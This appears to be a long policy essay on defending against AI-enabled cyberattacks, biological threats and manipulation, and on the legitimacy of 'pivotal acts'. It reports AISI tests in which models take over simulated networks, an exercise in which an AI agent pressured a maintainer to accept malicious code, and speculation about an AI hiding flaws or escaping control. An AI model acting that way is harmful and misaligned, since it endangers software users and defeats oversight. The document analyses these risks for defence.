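In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public. It therefore decided who would be defended first. In June it added about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

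Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla is well placed to do this because it employs engineers who know the code, and it can send updates straight to its users.

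Most open-source projects have few people working on them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research on widely used projects, which found that 94% had fewer than ten developers responsible for over 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic has used Claude to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it employs six outside security firms to check what Claude finds. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded Anthropic's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

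| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. By November Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they judged 94% to be real. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Maintainers are another limit. In May they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

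The backlog is probably less alarming than it looks, because some reports are recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. About 3,200 of the reports also went to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. But even a generous correction would leave thousands of confirmed or likely flaws that an attacker with a similar model could also find.

### Sending a fix with the report

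OpenAI's Daybreak programme tries to save maintainers' time. In the part called Patch the Planet, outside security researchers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write and test a patch before the maintainers have to look at anything. The maintainers then decide whether to accept the patch.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects. It also lists 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted patches amount to about 24% of the issues, while 12% of Anthropic's reports have a known patch. The comparison is rough, because Patch the Planet works with projects that agreed to take part and the two companies count different things. Still, it suggests that a tested patch is more useful to a busy maintainer than another report.

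In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. A later Google agent, CodeMender, also writes patches. Google said in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's fixes to open-source projects over six months, after people reviewed each one.

Companies can move faster on their own code. OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, and by June it had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also reports that software judged over 500,000 findings to be fixed, but this is weaker evidence because no person confirmed them. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

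In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that a model trained for security work had found two previously unknown flaws in the Google Chrome engine that runs web pages' code. Google fixed the bug OpenAI reported. In the core of one popular operating system, the same model had found more than 400 flaws that could let an intruder gain extra powers, and OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

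### From release to installation

Anthropic counts patches that maintainers have released, and OpenAI counts those they have accepted. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Neither company's totals include the share of vulnerable machines that now run repaired software, which would be the best measure of progress.

Jennifer Roberts, an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped to run DARPA's contest, said that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that other sectors take 60 to 90 days. If an AI cut the time to write a patch from two weeks to an hour, and nothing else changed, healthcare's average would fall from 491 days to about 477.

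Hospitals have reasons to install patches slowly. A bad patch can stop equipment that patients depend on, and the hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to change the equipment. AI could help by finding which machines run the faulty software and by testing patches on copies of unusual systems. DARPA's programme manager says he spends much of his time discussing testing with infrastructure companies. Until a patch arrives, hospitals can also protect themselves in other ways, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity.

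### How fast attack is improving

AISI measures a model's attack ability by the length of the hacking tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI expects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time on test tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

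AISI can no longer use this method to measure the best models precisely. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To compare models over time, AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which understates what the newest models can do.

A harder test simulates an attack on a company. The AI starts with access to one part of a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

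The simulated company has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the AI is not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that AI can take over a small, poorly defended network once it is inside. Many real organisations have networks like this, but the best defended ones do not. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports a September test by the security company Irregular, concludes that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This is encouraging for hardening, although a stronger model might succeed against those targets.

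Restricting the best models gives defenders a limited head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview equally fast, but even ten months would be too short for a hospital that needs 491 days to install a patch.

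### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, extra investment favours attack when both sides invest little and defence when both invest a lot.

A simplified version of the cyber model shows why. Suppose each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and defenders miss it, which happens with probability p × (1 − p). If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9% of them. If each finds half, attackers can use 25%. At 90% the share falls back to 9%, and at 99% to about 1%. At first, extra searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side has not seen. Later,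 defenders have found nearly everything, so attackers gain almost nothing from searching more.

AI could move both sides along this curve by making flaws easier to find. But an attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to go a long way along it to be safe. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently has a 99% chance of finding each one, attackers still have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that defenders missed.

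The model also leaves out many advantages on each side, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several. Attackers can choose their target and timing, and defenders have more bureaucracy. But defenders outnumber attackers, and an attacker may have to get through every layer of defence. The model's most important assumption here, though, is that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it.

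### An example with a delay

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and nobody adds any more. Before AI, attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding any given flaw they don't yet know, and defenders have a 2% chance. AI then makes both chances twenty times higher, 20% and 40%. Users install each fix some months after defenders find the flaw.

If a is the attackers' monthly chance, d the defenders' and L the delay in months, then once t is at least L, the number of flaws that attackers know and can still use after t months is on average

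100 × (1 − (1 − a)^t) × (1 − d)^(t − L)

Before month L no fix is in place, so the last factor is 1. With the faster search and a three-month delay, attackers have found 74% of the flaws after six months. By then, fixes are in place only for flaws that defenders found in the first three months, which leaves 22% of all flaws open. Attackers can therefore use about 16 flaws (100 × 0.74 × 0.22).

| Usable flaws after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
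|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, three-month delay | 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| With AI, sixteen-month delay | 49 | 74 | 93 | 2 |
| With AI, three-month delay | 49 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| With AI, one-month delay | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, AI makes the program much more dangerous at first, but much safer within two years, whatever the delay. How long the danger lasts depends on the delay. After a year, a user with a sixteen-month delay, about the healthcare average, has over 90 usable flaws, compared with about 11 without AI.

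In another scenario, defenders get the better AI six months before attackers, who do not search for flaws until they get it too. Attackers then never have more than about three usable flaws at once if fixes take three months to install, but they still reach 89 if fixes take sixteen months. A restricted release like Anthropic's can therefore do a lot for organisations that install fixes quickly, but very little for the slowest ones unless they also speed up.

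The example is too hopeful in one respect. Developers keep adding code to real software, so the stock of flaws does not simply shrink. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's warning that AI will probably produce more products to defend, and more complicated ones, though it may also help people design them with fewer flaws. Anthropic expects developers eventually to catch most flaws before release, which would keep the stock small. But a more capable model can find flaws in old code that earlier models missed, as Mozilla's experience suggests. Each new generation of AI could then start another dangerous period, and defenders would have to get through it before the next one began.

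The example may be too gloomy in another respect, because attackers do not use every flaw they could find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats security as a game in which the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. An attacker may not bother searching if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair the damage soon after a break-in. This deterrent works best against criminals, who compare the cost of an attack with the profit. A rogue AI trying to escape its developer's control might value one successful break-in so highly that it would keep searching anyway.

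### Ruling out flaws instead of finding them

Defenders could escape this race by writing software in which certain flaws cannot occur. The easier way is to use a memory-safe language, which stops a program from reading or writing parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. On Anthropic's list, about two-thirds of the flaws with public CVE numbers (standard identifiers for known flaws) are memory errors of this kind. Anthropic suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages. That would remove most such errors, including those nobody has found, but it wouldn't fix other kinds of flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password.

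Formal verification covers every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. People write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do, and then prove that the code meets it.

The best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving the 54 million lines in DARPA's final correct would take about 68,000 person-years.

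Proofs do prevent real errors. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for the processor), and proved that most of it translates code correctly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They also found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, but no wrong translations in the proved parts after about six years of processor time.

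AI could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification. This job suits a modestly aligned system particularly well, because a small, trusted program can check a proof whatever its length or author. A sound checker would reject a false proof from an AI trying to hide a flaw. The AI could still help its users write a specification that permits the flaw, so people have to read and understand the specification themselves.

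A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors predict what a program will do next, and showed that it could make even correct programs leak secrets. Proving the code correct also doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, or an engineer from misconfiguring a secure program. When AISI used frontier models to examine its own cloud computers, the models found misconfigurations. The methods that took more human effort gave the most conclusive and usable results.

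Even if AI cuts the cost of proofs a hundredfold, it will probably make sense to start with small programs that many others depend on, such as encryption software, operating-system kernels, and the barriers that keep AI agents inside their assigned machines. A hospital would still need patches for its other software and someone to install them.

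## Defence against biological attack and manipulation

Defences against biological attack and manipulation are harder to spread than software repairs, which a company can copy to a million computers at almost no cost, even if the owners are slow to install them. Somebody has to manufacture every air filter and every dose of vaccine, and a warning about manipulation only helps people who remember it at the right moment. The single domain theorem is also hardest to dismiss in biology.

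### How much AI helps an untrained attacker

The best public evidence comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the developers' misuse filters. The rest had only the internet.

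Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

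Newer models have made the trial partly out of date. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle, though they would not help much with a lack of hands-on skill. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models scored 55 to 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Neither result shows what would happen in a laboratory, since the trial's models also did well on written tests.

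The trial also provides little evidence about attackers with some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards without waiting for proof that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, because they could no longer rule it out. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, because a company may be unable to rule out a danger that later turns out to be small.

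Evidence on 2026 models is thinner. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The company concluded that neither its own model, Beam, nor the Chinese model Kimi K3 gave them material help. That is a strong conclusion from a study too small for statistical significance, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. How much a 2026 model would help a novice in a real laboratory is therefore not publicly known.

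### Screening DNA orders

Most researchers who need a particular piece of DNA order it from a company. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, staff investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Of the five biological defences considered here, screening is the only one that can stop an attack before anyone is exposed.

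Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has estimated that its members have about 80% of world capacity. Gammack, the head of one such supplier, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the business.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and use software verified by a federal agency to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect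 in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US requirements may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of companies screened orders and each caught 90% of dangerous ones, an attacker who picked a company at random would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which companies don't screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of them. The funder therefore also wants to make it hard for outsiders to tell which suppliers would let an order through.

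AI can help people evade screening and help suppliers improve it. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests, but they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Screening can therefore improve almost as quickly as other software. But Monrad and colleagues warn that, because of new laboratory methods, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and they are prepared to give screening less priority if it becomes less robust than they hoped.

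### Looking for new diseases in wastewater

Infected people shed genetic material from viruses into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. A laboratory can test a sewage sample for one particular virus, or it can sequence all the genetic material and look for anything unusual. Testing for one virus is cheap and sensitive but finds only that virus. In 2022 British health officials used targeted testing to find poliovirus in London's sewage, and they offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children although nobody had been paralysed.

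Sequencing everything can reveal a virus that nobody expected, but most of the fragments come from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus. In a city of five million, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments a day would then see about ten from the virus once 5,000 people are infected. Reading ten times as many fragments would give the same signal at 500 infections. If infections double every four days, the signal would arrive about 13 days earlier. At recent prices, a billion fragments cost very roughly $1,000 to sequence, so the extra sequencing would cost the city around $9,000 a day.

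By 2024 the US programme was testing wastewater from sites that served well over 100 million people, but nearly all of this was for listed diseases. Far fewer sites sequence all the genetic material in their samples. AI could sort the genetic fragments faster and pick out sequences that look engineered. A startup called Radical Numerics says its model can already identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens, and that it works offline. Wastewater monitoring can't stop an attack by itself, because people still have to collect the samples and an official has to be willing and able to act on a strange sequence before anyone is visibly ill.

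### Respirators and clean air

Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps work without anyone knowing which virus is in the air. An N95 respirator that fits well removes at least 95% of the particles used to test it. Reusable rubber models with replaceable filters last much longer than disposable ones. At an assumed price of $40 each, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. In March 2020, US officials estimated that the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. AI might improve the fit of respirators or help distribute them, but factories have to make them before the emergency and people have to wear them.

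Cleaner indoor air asks less of the people it protects. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus settles at

concentration = virus released per hour / (room volume × removal rate)

where the removal rate counts how many times an hour ventilation, filters or lamps clean a roomful of air. Raising the rate from two to six cuts the concentration to a third. It does much less for two people talking face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before it has mixed with the rest of the air.

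Far-ultraviolet light can raise the removal rate much further. It damages microbes, but the dead outer layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Their lamps had the same effect as 184 more air changes an hour, which cut the bacteria in the air to about 1.6% of the level with ventilation alone (3/187). The chamber had no people in it, so the experiment did not directly measure the effect on infections. The lamps also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove.

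Few buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps, which typically cost hundreds of dollars or more each. In 2023 ASHRAE, a professional society of building engineers, published a standard for indoor air during outbreaks, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. AI could help design cheaper lamps and work out where to put them, but electricians would still have to install them room by room.

### Vaccines within months

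A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a particular pathogen, so developers usually need to know which pathogen they are targeting. Design is no longer the slow part. In January 2020 Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's in Britain, came 326 days after the sequence was published. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved a few days at most. To save more time, AI would have to speed up trials and manufacturing, for example by predicting which designs would fail or helping factories to switch products.

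CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine to 100 days. That could still be too slow without other defences. An outbreak that doubles every four days would double 25 times in 100 days, growing more than 30-million-fold if it did not run out of people to infect. If masks and clean air slowed the doubling time to ten days, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period.

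Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### When AI out-argues experts

Manipulation is harder to define as an attack, because the same skills can win an honest argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong those skills have become. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to change their view on a British political issue. They were not told whether the partner was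 human.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p over a control group, and AI raised it by 21p.

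When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a single conversation changing an election months later, but less so for a bank, because an attacker may only need one employee to do one thing today. The study did not test anything like that, and people may guard a password more carefully than part of a £1 bonus.

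AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

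In the study, only the limit on length and speed closed the gap. A messaging service could impose such a limit, but an attacker could use another channel. Coaching the debaters for eight hours gained them one point, which could have been chance, so better human advocates are unlikely to be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

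Teaching people to recognise older forms of manipulation has had modest results. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation tricks, which improved their ability to recognise the tricks by about 5%. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Neither experiment tested people against an AI that was trying to manipulate them.

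For high-stakes decisions, an institution can instead limit what one persuaded person can do. A bank can require two employees to approve a large transfer and have one of them ring the customer on a number already on file. In AISI's July exercise, an AI agent pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but a project that requires two approvals does not have to rely on one volunteer's judgement. These checks are slower, and an AI could try to persuade both people, but they can work even if nobody recognises the manipulation.

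### Foreseen and unforeseen attacks

| Defence | Against an attack nobody foresaw | What slows its spread | Does it protect people without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Weak unless the sequence resembles a known threat | Laws and suppliers' costs | Only if attackers can't find a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Wastewater tests for listed diseases | None | Sampling and laboratory work | Yes, if officials share and act on the warning |
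| Sequencing everything in wastewater | Good, once enough people are infected | Cost, and officials' readiness to act | Yes, on the same condition |
| Respirators, filters and far-ultraviolet light | Good if the disease spreads through the air | Factories, installation and use | Yes, by slowing the outbreak |
| New vaccines | None at first, then potentially strong | Trials and manufacturing | Yes, if they reduce transmission |
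| Two-person approval | Good against manipulation of one person | Staff time | Rarely |

Defences that cover only some targets help more against an epidemic than against a hacker. A hacker can search for the one hospital that has not installed a security patch, whereas a virus spreads through whatever contacts people have. If filters and masks prevent enough infections to make the outbreak shrink, they also protect people who have neither. Manipulation resembles hacking when the attacker needs only one helper. If an AI contacts 10,000 employees and one in 1,000 would comply without training, training that stops nine in ten of those who would still leaves an average of one who complies.

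Clean air and respirators also work against several airborne viruses at once, while each new virus may need its own vaccine. These two measures don't help against a disease that spreads through food or insects, or one that attacks crops. But they are the defences that can help from the first day of an unforeseen airborne attack. They are also among the defences that AI can speed up least, because they depend on factories and electricians. A country that waits for better AI before it starts building them will still need time to manufacture and install the equipment.

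## Authority and legitimacy under each plan

A city can put air filters in its own schools without asking any other country, but a company that melted the world's AI chips would have almost nobody's permission. Supporters of a pivotal act answer that permission matters little if everyone would otherwise die. The strength of that answer depends on which kind of permission the actor lacks, because people use "legitimate" to mean at least four different things.

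### Four meanings of legitimacy

- **Legal permission.** The law allows the actor to do it.
- **Consent.** The people it affects have agreed, either directly or through representatives they chose.
- **Accountability.** Afterwards, outsiders can find out what the actor did, punish any wrongdoing and make the actor repair the damage.
- **Emergency justification.** The danger was so great and so close, and the alternatives so poor, that the actor was right to go ahead without permission.

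An action can have one of these without the others. A passer-by who breaks a car window to rescue a child doesn't have the owner's consent, but the emergency justifies breaking the window. A court can still make her pay for the damage if it turns out there was no child. A parliament can pass a law that lets its spies break into foreign computers, even though the owners haven't consented.

| | Melting the world's AI chips | A hospital group repairing its own software |
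|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | None for a company. A state can authorise its own agents, but not under other countries' laws | Yes, apart from limits in suppliers' contracts |
| Consent | None from the owners of the chips or from most governments | Yes, from the owner of the computers |
| Accountability | Only if the actor still submits to courts that it could now ignore | Managers, regulators and patients' lawyers can all demand answers |
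| Emergency justification | The whole case rests on it | Not needed |

The plan to copy fifty researchers and run them at high speed could be legal, and the researchers could volunteer. But if their work let them decide how powerful AI would behave everywhere, billions of people would live with a decision they had no part in. Hardening the world becomes more difficult to justify when defenders start to monitor other people.

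### Harm from the intention alone

Andrew Critch's main objection to pivotal acts applies years before anyone carries one out. His 2022 argument concerns AI developers that plan to shut down every other AGI project by force, which includes hacking, physical sabotage, threats, and AI-generated media campaigns designed to close competitors down. His argument doesn't cover acts that leave other projects alone, such as raising human intelligence.

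He expects the plan to leak, because employees change jobs and talk. Rivals would then fear for their physical safety as well as their business, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They would also want to reach AGI first to protect their own ideas about how to make it safe. Both motives would make them hurry and take more risks.

The plan would also damage the developer, which would have to hire people willing to break the law and would lose the cooperation of other institutions. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well and might mistake a newcomer with ordinary doubts for a traitor. If the team got a very powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, which would make it harder to judge an irreversible decision well.

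These are predictions, and Critch offers no example of a developer that followed this course. He was relieved to find in 2022 that the leading AI companies did not hold such a plan. Rivals also have many other reasons to race, so nobody knows how much fear the plan would add. Still, the effect should be largest when several companies are close together in the race, as they are now, because each has a real chance of building powerful AI first.

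Critch accepts that one safe system doesn't protect anyone if unsafe projects continue, but he rejects the conclusion that the company with the safe system must stop those projects itself. He argues that long before the company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems to show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring about regulation.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware without killing people, such as non-nuclear devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Humanity could use them against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was developing AGI recklessly. But he opposes AI companies planning to build these weapons.

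Yudkowsky called this obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more contagious or deadly), because that should be vastly simpler. This is a serious objection for anyone relying on governments to act in time, but it gives a company no authority. If governments have considered creating such a power and refused, a company that goes ahead is defying them, which is worse than acting without having asked.

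### A power that cannot be limited by a promise

Paul Christiano objects to the power that the act requires. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI company gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order. He thinks existing states would rightly see that power as a threat to their existence.

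The company might sincerely intend to stop after dealing with the chips, but no government could rely on that, because nobody could hold the company to its promise afterwards. Its leaders might change their minds, lose control to a colleague, or decide that the danger required one more intervention. A government that learned of the plan would therefore have good reason to seize or sabotage the company before the system was ready, and a foreign government might consider a military strike.

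Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. In the discussion of Critch's argument, an engineer said that designing a chip-melting machine is only a small part of the job. Somebody then has to build factories and custom equipment, order parts that take months to arrive, and find out why the first version doesn't work. All this would cost billions of dollars and employ many people who might talk. The engineer compared the project to Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Two states probably used it to attack a single kind of equipment, and the engineer estimated that it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the machines.

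Another commenter replied that living cells build complicated machines from simple ingredients, so an AI might find a design that needs no large factory. That could make secrecy possible, but the engineer answered that somebody would still have to make the first such machine. The objection also matters less if a government carries out the act, because it would not need to hide the project from its own authorities. Its citizens might have voted for it. Other countries still would not have consented, however, and they would probably fear a government with an army more than they would fear a company.

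Christiano would rather rely on ordinary political influence. He admits that a policy restricting powerful computers would be a historically unusual success, but he thinks its chances are much better than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity. One participant in the debate described a trade-off in which a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. On this view, a pivotal act requires enormous technical ability but not political agreement, whereas Christiano expects a developer to have a much smaller technical advantage and so to need that agreement.

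### Should people be free to discuss pivotal acts?

Some people who share Critch's hope for a gentler process still object to treating pivotal acts as a shameful subject. One defender of the concept supposes that humanity has only a 10% chance of needing a pivotal act. Making the idea unspeakable would then slightly improve the odds in the 90% of cases where nobody needs one, but leave people unprepared in the other 10%. The defender thinks most of humanity's hope lies in such an act and puts the chance that a pivotal process saves the future at only about 2 to 5%, but is happy to encourage people to take both seriously.

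A critic in the same exchange gives planned pivotal acts about the same 2 to 5%. The critic also thinks that among people who worry about AI, the stigma falls instead on gradual solutions, which they often dismiss as naive. Both sides could therefore accept open discussion and still disagree about which plan is likely to work.

Critch's argument leaves room for open discussion of pivotal acts. A researcher who publishes an analysis of one has no means of carrying it out, so rivals have little to fear from her. They have more to fear from an AI company that adopts one as its plan. Secrecy would add to their suspicion, because rivals who uncovered one hidden plan would have reason to suspect others. Open discussion also lets people ask awkward questions. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would control the drones that enforce a supposedly more acceptable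 plan, and whether the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens.

### When there is no time to ask

The other reply is that an emergency may leave no option that everyone would agree to. Suppose a company has strong evidence that a rival will release a catastrophic system tomorrow, and no government will act before next month. Hardly anyone would say the company must let everyone die rather than break into the rival's computers.

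International law already makes allowance for emergencies, and its conditions are a useful guide. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out when a state that breaks an obligation to another state may plead necessity. The act has to be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states involved or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency can't use the plea.

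Stopping tomorrow's release could meet the first two conditions. Melting every GPU on Earth would struggle to meet any of them, because it would destroy equipment that other countries rely on, most of it held by people who were never going to build a dangerous AI. Any AI company would also struggle to meet the last condition, since a developer that raced towards AGI helped create the danger it now wants to avert. These rules bind states rather than companies, and nobody wrote them with extinction in mind. They will not persuade someone who is certain that the alternative is extinction.

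An emergency that people have foreseen for years is a poor excuse for acting without authority. Firefighters may break down a door without the owner's consent because legislators gave them that power in advance, along with rules for using it and ways to complain. Governments could grant similar powers for a narrowly defined AI emergency. If they refuse, an emergency might still justify acting without authority, but someone would have to judge whether it was real.

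### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why that judgement is dangerous even when everybody means well. Suppose several actors can each carry out the same act alone, and each will do it only if it seems good for the world. The most optimistic of them then decides for everyone. If the act is in fact harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

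1 − (1 − p)^N

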